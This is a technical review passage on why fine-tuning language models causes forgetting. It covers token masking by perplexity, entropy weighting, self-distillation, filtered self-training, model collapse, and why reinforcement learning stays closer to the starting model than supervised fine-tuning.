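| Model and training task | Human answers | Self-rewritten | Self-output | Human answers, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38.2 / −21.8 | −3.2 / −4.7 | −8.1 / 5.7 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
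| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −36.7 / −22.8 | −14.1 / −28.8 | −1.7 / 9.1 | −2.9 / 7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −34.7 / −2.2 | −5.3 / −9.6 | 3.1 / 1.6 | −0.2 / 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14.1 / −17.8 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.3 / 9.6 | −0.3 / 6.4 |

Masking prevented nearly all of the forgetting without any model-written text, so that benefit doesn't require it. On the trained task, training on the model's own output still did better than masking in three of the four settings.

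The result might have come from training on fewer tokens, so Wu and colleagues also tried masking a random quarter of the tokens, and then the most predictable quarter. Neither helped Llama on MBPP, where backward transfer was −40% with random masking and −33% with the predictable tokens masked, about the same as with no mask. Gemma's results are less clear, because both of these masks also removed most of its forgetting (−8.6% for random tokens and −7.9% for predictable ones, against −38.2% with no mask), but only masking the surprising tokens kept its MBPP score from falling.

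When Gemma 2 9B picked the tokens to mask for Gemma 2 2B, backward transfer was −3.8% and task improvement was −7.3%, both worse than when the 2B model scored the tokens itself. Tokens that the larger model predicts easily can still surprise the smaller one, so the relevant perplexity seems to be that of the model being trained.

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama on three sets of its own MBPP programs: all correct, three quarters correct, and all wrong. Its MBPP accuracy was 59.3% before training and 60.6%, 59.3% and 56.1% after training on the respective sets. Its GSM8K score stayed between 77% and 78% in all three cases. Training on predictable text therefore preserved the model's other skills whether or not the text was correct, but correctness affected what the model learned about the task.

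### The size of the weight updates

Wu and colleagues explain the protection by how far training moves the weights. They mostly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, ΔW, to add to them. The size (L2 norm) of ΔW after training on MBPP measures how far each dataset moved the model.

| Model | Human answers | Self-rewritten | Self-output | Human answers, masked |
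|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.75 | 7.31 | 6.53 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.69 | 5.78 | 4.03 | 0.45 |

For Llama, the order fits the explanation because low-probability tokens produce larger gradients and human answers contain more of them. The update from human answers also spread over more independent directions in weight space. The order doesn't fit for Gemma, whose own rewritten answers moved the weights slightly further than the human answers did, even though backward transfer was −3.2% with the rewritten answers and −38.2% with the human ones.

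Wu and colleagues also trained Llama on unmasked human answers, using weight decay and dropout to keep the weight change ΔW about as small as it was with masking. One such run ended with a ΔW norm of 0.54 and a backward transfer of −11.2%, while the masked run had a norm of 0.55 and a backward transfer of +1.9%. The direction of the update must therefore matter as well as its size, which agrees with other evidence that the size of the weight change predicts forgetting poorly.

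An update of 0.5 is also small, which suggests that masked training changed the model very little. Gemma solved 193 of the 378 MBPP test tasks both before and after masked training. Without any fine-tuning, the model would also show zero forgetting and zero improvement.

### Learning or avoided damage

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the trained task in all four settings in the first table, so much of the advantage of masking comes from avoiding this damage. Gemma scored 28.1% on MATH before training, 21.7% after training on human solutions and 30.3% after masked training. Of the 8.6-point gap between the two trained models, 6.4 points are the loss caused by the human solutions and 2.2 points are a gain over the untrained model.

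This harm is also not universal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the human MBPP answers raised Gemma 2 9B's MBPP score by 7.1% and its other scores by 4.7% on average. Masking increased the MBPP gain to 13.5% but reduced the average gain elsewhere to 2.6%. The MBPP accuracy of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell by 11.6% without masking and 6.1% with it.

The learning rate, which scales each training step, accounts for a lot of the damage. When Wu and colleagues reduced it from 2e-5 to 1e-7, a factor of 200, Llama's backward transfer after ordinary fine-tuning on MBPP went from −34.7% to −1.6%, and its task improvement went from −2.2% to +1.3%. Masking at the same low rate gave +1.4% and +2.2%, respectively. Gemma still forgot 4.7% at the low rate without a mask, so masking kept a small lead, but most of the gap had closed. Masking is less sensitive to the choice of learning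 rate, which is a useful advantage but a more modest one than the 35-point gap suggests. Similarly, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (ICLR 2026) reports that a smaller learning rate removes much of the general degradation while keeping comparable performance on the trained task.

The small gains on MBPP are probably within the noise. In one run, Wu and colleagues penalized KL divergence from the starting model and reported a weight change of 0, yet the model solved five more of the 378 MBPP tasks, a 2.24% improvement. A model whose weights haven't changed can't have learned anything, although it's odd that a penalty with a coefficient of only 0.00001 froze it. Masked training gained Llama seven tasks, and the paper gives two MBPP scores for the untrained Llama, 59.3% and 59.8%, which are two tasks apart. The gains on MATH from masking and self-output are larger, at two to three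 points, and are more likely to be real.

Some of the measured forgetting may also be a change of format. After ordinary fine-tuning on MATH, Mistral 7B's score on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K fell from 31.7% to exactly zero. A model that had only become worse at arithmetic would still get some answers right. GSM8K scoring looks for the final number after a marker of four hash signs, and the human MATH solutions end differently, so Mistral probably stopped writing the marker. This is still damage, because the prompt asks for that format, but it is different from getting worse at arithmetic. GSM8K also accounts for more than half of Llama's average performance loss after training on MBPP.

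### What the curves show about speed

Gemma's accuracy on MBPP levelled off earlier with self-output or masked human answers than with unmasked human answers. The low training loss under masking is not evidence of faster learning, because the mask removes the tokens with the highest loss from the average before training begins. With τ at 2.5, every remaining token starts with a loss of at most 0.92.

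The number of epochs (passes through the training data) to peak accuracy is a better measure of speed, but it means little when accuracy hardly rises. On MBPP, Gemma's score was the same after masked training as before it, and much lower after ordinary training. Its curves therefore show how soon the model settles near its starting score with masking and how soon it settles at a worse score without it. Llama's score rose by only a few tasks. The study is good evidence that removing surprising tokens makes training safer for other skills, but only weak evidence that the model learns the new skill in fewer steps.

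### Which surprising tokens do the harm

A mask based on probability alone treats all improbable tokens alike. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cases. An improbable training token may carry new information if the model is uncertain, but it may be noise if the model confidently prefers a sound alternative. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model hard toward the token in both cases. Liu, Wu and colleagues, who also select tokens by probability in *ProFit*, leave some out because a question usually has many good answers, and training on only one makes the model overfit to its incidental wording.

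*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes surprising tokens by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is near zero when the model is sure and high when many tokens seem possible. The paper calls a token with low probability and low entropy a "confident conflict". These tokens form a visible cluster in ordinary training data and are nearly absent from text that the model sampled itself. Masking only the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy almost eliminated forgetting in the paper's tests.

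One proposed explanation is that the gradient is very large when the correct token conflicts with a confident prediction. Measured at the model's scores (logits), the gradient is only modestly larger in that case. If the correct token has a probability of 0.01 and a single rival has 0.99, the gradient has a length of about 1.4, compared with about 1.0 if the other 0.99 is spread evenly over 99 tokens. The damage more likely occurs because reversing a confident prediction takes a larger total change, with many steps pushing down the same strongly preferred token, and that preference is probably also useful in other contexts.

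Masking hurt performance here too. When Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, a small Qwen model's average mathematics score fell from 68.3 before training to 65.6. Their method instead multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so confident conflicts still have a small effect on training. The model trained this way scored 69.3, compared with 69.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and its general abilities dropped by 1.0 points instead of 4.6.

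The results for Qwen2.5 32B are more informative because this model had something to learn. Its average rose from 43.8 to 66.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 65.5 with entropy weighting, but entropy weighting reduced the loss in general abilities from 3.2 points to 1.1. The training answers in these experiments came from a larger Qwen model, so surprising tokens can also do harm in model-written text.

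Weighting by entropy assumes that the model's confident beliefs are worth keeping. Diao and colleagues point out that the method would make outdated facts harder to correct and protect confident mistakes along with confident knowledge.

### Surprising tokens worth learning

A perplexity mask drops improbable tokens, including those that would teach the model something new. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so no model could already know the facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3 4B's multiple-choice accuracy from 53.5% to 83.5%. Selective token masking with a threshold of 2.5 caused no forgetting, but left accuracy at 53.8%. Higher thresholds let the model learn more, but forgetting rose to about the level of ordinary fine-tuning.

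Lowering the learning rate was also a poor compromise on these facts. Prashant and colleagues chose the largest rate that kept forgetting below two points on their validation tests, and Qwen reached 65.8% at that rate. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* gives more weight to whole examples with a low loss. This method reached 77.5%, but it lowered the average score on general tests by 8.0 points, nearly as much as the 9.6-point drop from ordinary fine-tuning.

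Their alternative keeps every token and changes the size of the steps. For plain gradient descent, they prove that one training step with learning rate η on a batch with loss L can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A step can change the probability of an old answer only in proportion to its length, and its length is the learning rate times the gradient, which can't exceed a constant times √L. They therefore set η in proportion to 1/√L, so that the model takes small steps while the text still surprises it and longer ones later. Qwen then reached 83.3% on the invented authors, and its general scores changed by +0.1 points on average. The bound is only an upper limit, and the experiments used a different optimiser from the one in the proof, but the result is hard to square with the idea that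 surprising tokens do damage whenever a model learns them. Much of the harm seems to come from taking large steps while the loss is high.

Some methods deliberately favour surprising tokens. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) describes training a specialised teacher model by giving more weight to tokens on which the base model has a higher loss, because these tokens show where the base model lacks knowledge.

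The best-known method of this kind is selective language modelling, which Lin, Gou and colleagues developed in *Rho-1* (2024) for continued pretraining on web text. They first tracked each token's loss while TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. About half of the tokens had a low loss from the start, only 26% became clearly easier, 11% stayed hard, and the loss on the remaining 12% rose.

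To find the useful tokens, they trained a reference model on a small, high-quality set of mathematics texts and computed the excess loss of each web token:

$$L_\Delta(x_i) = L_\theta(x_i) - L_{\text{ref}}(x_i)$$

A token's excess loss is large when the model in training gives it a low probability but the reference model does not. Selective training uses only the 60 to 70% of tokens in each batch with the largest excess loss. TinyLlama's average accuracy over nine mathematics tests was 13.4% before either kind of training, 21.6% after ordinary training and 38.1% after selective training on the same pages. The selective runs reached the ordinary runs' accuracy five to ten times faster, a much clearer gain in speed than any in the masking study.

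However, the reference model brings in outside information. Its training set included mathematics problems written by GPT models, so it favours tokens typical of worked problems like those in the tests. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the web pages themselves, the best selection rule raised the average score only from 21.5% to 24.8%, on a slightly different set of tests.

Masking and selective language modelling both drop tokens that no competent model could predict, but selective language modelling tends to keep tokens that a model with more training in the subject could predict. Suppose the model in training gives a probability of 0.01 both to an arbitrary variable name and to the next step of a theorem it hasn't learned, while the reference model gives the name 0.02 and the step 0.67. The excess loss is then about 0.7 for the name and 4.2 for the step. Selective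 language modelling will probably drop the name and keep the step, while a perplexity mask drops both.

Dropping both kinds of surprising token does little harm when the model already knows most of the task, as Llama 3 8B did with short Python programs, because most of the surprising tokens are then matters of style. It does a lot of harm when the model is weak in the subject, as TinyLlama was in mathematics. Lin and colleagues were also training on billions of tokens to extend a model's knowledge, whereas Wu and colleagues were trying to protect a finished chat model from damage when fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples.

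Wu and colleagues tried a rule closer to selective language modelling, keeping only tokens that had become more predictable after ordinary fine-tuning on the same human answers. For Llama on MATH, this removed 67% of the tokens, and accuracy fell to 23.9%, lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. They had no high-quality data to train a reference model, and a model damaged by ordinary fine-tuning is a poor guide to which tokens are worth learning.

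## How a model can learn from text it wrote itself

Training a model on text it wrote itself does little damage, because such text contains few surprising tokens. Models often improve from this training, even though a model seems to have nothing to learn from an answer it already writes as often as its probabilities imply. The mathematics of a training step shows where the improvement can come from.

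### Why unaltered samples cancel out

Fine-tuning on an answer y to a question x moves the weights θ in the direction that raises ln p(y | x). Suppose the answers come from the model itself, with no change of temperature and no filter. The average direction over all the answers it might write is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

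The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the gradient of its probability divided by that probability. Averaging over the model's own samples multiplies this by the same probability, so the two cancel. This leaves the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because they sum to 1 whatever the weights are. Training on a single sampled answer still makes that answer more likely, but the gradients from different samples cancel on average.

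Suppose a question has only four possible answers, A to D, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, and that the model computes one score for each. As with tokens, training pushes the score of an answer with probability p up by 1 − p when it is the training answer and down by p when it is not. If the answer makes up a share q of the training text, the average push on its score is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p, which equals q − p. The balance therefore breaks when an answer is more or less common in the training text than in the model's own output.

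| Training answers | A (0.6) | B (0.3) | C (0.099) | D (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples at temperature 0.5 | +0.183 | −0.104 | −0.078 | −0.001 |
| Samples, keeping only A and B | +0.067 | +0.033 | −0.099 | −0.001 |
| Samples, keeping only B, the correct answer | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.099 | −0.001 |
| A human answer equal to D | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.099 | +0.999 |

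Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so A becomes more common in the training text than in the model's distribution, and training makes the model more likely to give A whether or not it is right. Dropping the two least likely answers makes both of the others more likely. Keeping only the correct answer pushes the model strongly in a useful direction, nearly as strongly as the human answer does.

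The human answer, D, takes much longer to learn than B, which the model wrote itself. A is twice as probable as B, so B's score is only 0.69 (ln 2) below A's. D's score is 6.4 below A's, so the model has to change about nine times as much before it prefers D. Training on filtered self-output is faster here because the model was already close to giving the right answer.

A learning signal can therefore come from selecting among the model's answers, sampling them in an altered way, or adding information the model lacked, such as a human answer or a teacher that is given the correct answer. Selection and altered sampling can only move probability among answers the model already produces, so no filter can keep D if D never appears in the samples. This limit applies to each question separately. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so a habit strengthened by training on one question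 may help it solve another that it could not solve before.

Most of the self-output in the fine-tuning experiments differed from plain samples of the model. Wu and colleagues, for example, both changed how they sampled and selected among the outputs. When a model rewrites a human answer, its output also includes information from that answer.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested the prediction of no average change on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on all its answers, right or wrong, and then answered the same questions again, for five rounds. With ordinary settings, the entropy of its next-token probabilities fell from 0.293 to 0.117 over four rounds, so the model became much surer of its own wording.

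Sumit and colleagues traced this to two common practices. Their sampler used top-p truncation, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a set level, here 0.95. At 73% of positions the top token reached that level alone, so the sampler always chose it. They also trained on every answer twice. The first pass moves the model towards the answer it wrote, so that answer is no longer a fair sample of the model's current output. The second pass then pushes the model further in the same direction. With a single pass over untruncated samples, the entropy stayed flat, moving only from 0.292 to 0.296 over four rounds. They ran this version only once, but the result matches the derivation's prediction.

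### Simple self-distillation

In April 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple turned altered sampling into a training method in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions in the ordinary way. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs, but never ran the programs or checked them against a reference.

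The improvement comes from the sampling settings. Qwen3-30B-Instruct wrote its training text at a temperature of 1.6, which makes less likely tokens more common. It chose each token from the 20 most likely, narrowed to the smallest set holding 80% of the probability. After training, the model wrote its test answers at a temperature of 0.9.

On the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming contest problems, the pass rate for single attempts rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The chance that at least one of five attempts passed rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so training had not narrowed the model to one solution per problem. Five other models from three families also improved, by 2 to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues also used the v6 problems to search for good temperatures, so the gain on 374 older problems, from 45.8% to 54.3%, is probably the safer estimate.

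Changing the temperature at test time did not match the gain from training, even though the training text differs from the model's own distribution only through temperature and truncation. Without this training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures tested. Its best score was almost 12 points below the trained model's.

One explanation is that some positions in a program leave the model more choice than others. At a "lock", syntax or logic allows only one sensible token, though many wrong ones keep a little probability. At a "fork", such as the start of a function, several tokens lead to different workable solutions. A high temperature helps at forks, because the model tries more approaches, but it also makes wrong tokens more likely at locks. A low temperature does the reverse, so a single temperature for the whole program has to be a compromise.

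Training on truncated samples treats the two kinds of position differently. If S is the set of tokens that survive truncation, the target probability of a token v in S is

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u \in S} p(u)^{1/T}}$$

and every token outside S has a target of zero. Take a lock where the right token has a probability of 0.99 and ten wrong ones have 0.001 each. At a temperature of 1.6 the right token still holds 88% of the probability, so it alone passes the 80% limit, and its target is 1. Now take a fork with three good options at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.23 and ten bad ones at 0.002 each. The three good options survive with targets of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27. The bad tokens disappear in both cases, and at the fork the good ones become more even. Software that samples from the trained model can then use a higher temperature with less risk of picking a bad token.

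The method also requires the model to be fairly confident at most locks already. If the right token at a lock has a probability of only 0.9 and ten rivals have 0.01 each, the same settings give the right token a target of 0.77, so training makes that position less reliable.

Zhang and colleagues built a toy problem with one fork followed by three locks, whose chance of success they could calculate exactly. With the best single temperature for each model, the original had an 8.3% chance of success (at temperature 0.64) and the trained one had 13.8% (at 2.09). In the real model, they found that training left less probability on unlikely tokens, and that raising the temperature at test time spread the choices out more than it had before training.

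One stress test fits the fork and lock account less well. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 2.0 with no truncation, which produced near-gibberish, with no usable code in about 62% of the outputs. Training on this text still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct to 48.1%, so the gain evidently doesn't come from learning correct programs. But according to their analysis, a model that fits untruncated samples perfectly behaves like the original model at a different temperature, and the best temperature they found for the original gave only 43.5%. Unless their search missed the matching temperature, something outside the fork and lock account contributes to the gain.

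The method also has side effects, mostly in small models. Both 30B models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on tests of mathematics, general programming and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same AIME, because it often replied with a block of code instead of a number.

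### Filtered self-training

The older way to get a learning signal from a model's own text is to select which samples to train on. In STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), the model writes out its reasoning for each question and trains only on the reasoning that led to the correct final answer. Later methods mostly keep this procedure but select samples differently. Reinforcement learning also rewards the better samples, but it draws new ones after each update and tends to stay closer to the starting model.

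STaR needs an answer key, which *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) replaces with the model's own judgement. The model writes eight solutions to each question and checks each solution in three ways. It guesses the question from the solution and compares the guess with the real question, looks for errors of fact or logic, and judges whether the solution is correct. It repeats each check five times, and a solution enters the training set only if it passes every time.

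Qwen3-4B rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on the 2026 AIME after this training, and from 39.3% to 46.0% on problems from a university-run mathematics tournament. It gained about four points on each of two sets of LiveCodeBench problems. The filter accounts for much of the gain. When Lee and Liang replaced the three checks with one prompt to judge whether the solution was correct, the average gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points. When they trained on unfiltered solutions to the programming problems, the model scored lower on both sets than it had before training.

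That last result seems to contradict simple self-distillation, which improved two other Qwen3 models of the same size without any filter. The sampling settings may explain the difference. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens even likelier, while Zhang and colleagues used 1.1 and 1.6 for their 4B models. Both outcomes are consistent with the derivation, because training on unfiltered samples only moves the model toward the distribution that the sampling settings produce. However, Llama 3.1 8B improved after training on samples drawn at 0.8 with stricter truncation, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

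A model that filters its own solutions gets no outside information, so the filter helps only if the model is better at recognising a good solution than at writing one. Running the code provides a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, asked Qwen3-14B to write complete small video games from a one-paragraph description. They kept a game for training only if the game engine started it without errors. After three rounds, the share of games that started without errors rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game the model had never trained on.

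The gain disappeared with a more lenient check that only opened and closed the project. That check accepted 887 of 888 games, but only 73 of those passed the strict check. One round of training on the same number of leniently chosen games left the rate at 8.6%, compared with 13.6% with the strict check. Adding exact copies of the reference games instead lowered the rate to 5.6%, so extra training text alone did not help.

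All 815 games that failed the strict check contained a parse error, a mistake such as a misspelled name that stops the engine from reading the code. This may be why a modest shift in probability brought such a large gain. Suppose a game has 500 tokens that must be exactly right, and the model gets each one wrong with a probability of 0.5%. The game would start 8% of the time. If training halved the chance of each error, it would start 29% of the time.

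Zhou and colleagues also measured how filter errors affect the gain from training, this time with Qwen3-4B on programming exercises. They built training sets of equal size with different shares of correct programs. A set with only correct programs raised the score by 7.4 points, a half-correct set by 3.6 and a quarter-correct set by 1.9, so the gain was almost proportional to the share of correct programs.

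Accepting wrong programs hurt the score far more than rejecting correct ones. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs, and filling the training set from the rest, changed the score by 0.03 points. Making a quarter of the set wrong programs lowered it by 1.6 points. A developer with enough samples can therefore use a filter that rejects many correct ones, but not one that accepts many wrong ones. This fits the poor results of training Mistral on its own lucky guesses at multiple-choice questions.

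### Surfacing old abilities or adding new ones

If selection only moves probability among answers that a model already produces, the trained model should give good answers more often but solve few problems that the original model couldn't. Researchers test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem even once in 64 attempts, that problem was already within its reach.

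Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, ran STaR-style training on Qwen3-4B in a toy programming language for editing text, where a program can check every answer exactly. After two rounds, the trained model solved 53.0% of the easier test tasks within eight attempts, compared with 46.0% for the original. With 64 attempts, the original solved more, 68.0% compared with 61.5%. The same reversal appeared on harder tasks and in all four repetitions of the training. The trained model had become better at producing its likelier solutions but had lost some of its rarer ones.

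Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for three rounds on about 250 solutions per round. Either Qwen itself or gpt-oss-120b, a larger and stronger open model from OpenAI, wrote the solutions, for questions from the same pool. They tested the results on 22 AIME problems that Qwen had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts before fine-tuning. Training on the larger model's solutions clearly improved performance on 8 to 11 of these problems, depending on the training run. Self-training did so on 0 to 2, whether Qwen's solutions were filtered by an answer key or by a majority vote among its own answers.

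On the ten problems that Qwen had never solved, the numbers were too small to tell the two methods apart. The experiment therefore shows that self-training does little for problems that are nearly out of reach, at least over three short rounds, but not that it never extends a model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues found signs that it sometimes does. After strict filtering, their small model gained 3.4 points on 96 new exercises that it had failed to solve in a limited number of earlier attempts. Those problems may have been just out of reach, or practice on other problems may have helped.

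### Repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the loop, so that each new model writes the next training set and selection builds on earlier selection. In Zhou and colleagues' work, the number of clean games the model produced for training grew from 67 to 123 to 186 over three rounds. The games also got better. One round of training on 67 games from a later model gave a clean-start rate of 22.4%, compared with 13.6% for 67 games from the first model.

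The gains from each round depend on how much the model can still improve. In Strozzi's experiment, the first round added 7.2 points on the easier tasks and the second added only 1.9, while on the harder tasks the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. Zhou and colleagues started with a model that had a lot of room to improve, since it failed nine times in ten, mostly through small mistakes. They also retrained from the original weights in each round and kept the 111 reference games in the training set, which limits how far mistakes can accumulate.

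Errors build up in the same way as improvements. Suppose the four-answer model trains on its own samples at a temperature of 0.5, fits them perfectly, and repeats the process. The probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.78, then 0.94, then 0.996. If B is the correct answer, its probability falls from 0.3 to 0.004 in three rounds. Real training fits its targets only partly, so the probabilities change more slowly, but in the same direction.

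Average scores can hide such losses. Xu and colleagues followed 1,163 mathematics problems of middling difficulty through three rounds of STaR. Mean accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 problems that it had previously solved at least half the time. Repeated tests of a model without this training produced about 8 such losses by chance. In the trivia loop of Sumit and colleagues, accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, but on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, it fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

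A filter that relies on the model can also appear to work while the model fails. Xu and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning version in which the majority vote served as the reward, and all three runs ended with the model repeating itself indefinitely. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the end, while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

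### Model collapse

At the extreme, repeated rounds lead to model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety and eventually quality. The best-known account is by Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), who experimented with a language model and two simpler kinds of generative model. As *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises the result, small errors build up in the early rounds and the model drifts away from the true distribution, and rare events later disappear for good unless fresh human data keeps coming in.

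Collapse can happen even when the sampler is unbiased. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.001 and the next training set contains 1,000 samples. The answer is missing from the set 37% of the time, and a model that fits the set closely then stops producing it. In other sets it appears two or three times and becomes more common, so its average frequency stays the same, as the zero gradient implies. But an answer that reaches zero can't return, because the loop has no other source of text. Biologists call the same process in small populations genetic drift. Truncation speeds up collapse by removing rare answers, and repeated passes over the data speed it up by fitting the model more closely to the answers that happened to appear.

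Sumit and colleagues found that entropy stayed flat over five rounds, but this doesn't rule out collapse over many more, because rare answers contribute little to average entropy. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes similar theoretical findings, in which recursive training cuts off the rare end of the distribution instead of weakening everything evenly. Accuracy on common questions is therefore a poor warning sign of collapse.

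Later research has qualified the 2024 result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. Developers rarely do that, and several studies have found that models stay stable if synthetic data is added to human data instead of replacing it. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), small fixed shares of human data don't seem to prevent collapse, but larger ones can.

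Filtering can also help. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data trained better models than the unverified data did and, in some settings, better than the full human-written set did. The filter has to be unbiased as well as accurate, though. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a perfect verifier can stabilise repeated training, but that one with a narrow view of the data removes variety and speeds up the collapse. Sumit and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when they kept only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident. The model retained 83% of its entropy per round, compared with 88% when they kept a random half, although they ran the confidence filter only once.

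## Why staying close to the starting model limits forgetting

Training a model on its own filtered outputs moves probability only among answers it already gives, so the trained model should stay close to the starting one. Two research groups have argued that staying close protects the model's other abilities. Both came to the idea by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from text it writes, and it writes new text after every update.

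### Equal gains, unequal losses

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one against the group's average. The reward depended only on success, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measured forgetting with six tests unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

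A method can seem to limit forgetting only because it taught the model little. To rule this out, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, and compared the ones that forgot least at each level of new-task accuracy. Reinforcement learning improved the new task while scores on other tasks hardly changed. With SFT, the other scores fell whenever the new task improved, and in mathematics they fell sharply even for small gains. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

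DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics answers for SFT, and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. Shenfeld and colleagues kept only the answers with the correct final result. Training on correct text from a language model can therefore cause a lot of forgetting, at least when a much stronger model wrote the text in its own style.

Some of the lost accuracy could still have come from a change in answer format, as probably happened when Mistral's arithmetic score fell to zero. Comparing the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs avoids that problem because it involves no answers. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means unchanged.

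Lambert describes an extreme case from a street-navigation experiment. On a test that replaced compass directions with "left" and "right", supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the model's accuracy per step from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

### The nearest correct distribution

A question often has many acceptable answers, so a model can be fully accurate with many different output distributions. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to end at the accurate distribution closest to the starting model, while SFT moves the model toward the distribution of its training answers, however far that is.

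Take the model that gives four answers, A to D, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, and suppose that B and D are both correct. A model that always answers B is fully accurate, and so is one that always answers D. If p is the starting distribution, S the set of correct answers and q any distribution that gives only correct answers, then

$$\min_q \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\ln p(S), \qquad \text{reached at } q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \text{ for } y \in S$$

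The accurate distribution closest to the starting model keeps that model's proportions among the correct answers, here 99.7% B and 0.3% D. Its distance from the starting model is −ln 0.301, or 1.20. A model that always answers D gets the same test score but is almost six times as far away, at 6.91.

Sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers produces this nearest distribution, so in principle filtered self-output is the training data that changes the model least while still leading to full accuracy. The distance depends only on how often the model was already right. It is 0.11 for a question the model gets right nine times in ten, and 4.6 for one it gets right once in a hundred.

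Reinforcement learning has a similar target. Its usual objective is the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. Lambert shows that the best possible distribution is then

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, every correct answer gains the same factor, so their proportions survive. At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, which takes B from 0.3 to 0.76. As β shrinks, the wrong answers disappear and only the filtered distribution remains. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*).

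Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training favors the solution nearest the starting model even without a KL penalty. They treat each update as two steps, keeping the correct part of the current distribution and then fitting the model to it. They show that repeating these steps leads to the nearest accurate distribution the model can represent. The proof assumes a mathematically simple family of models that excludes neural networks, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that real language models behave this way.

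### Predicting what a model will forget

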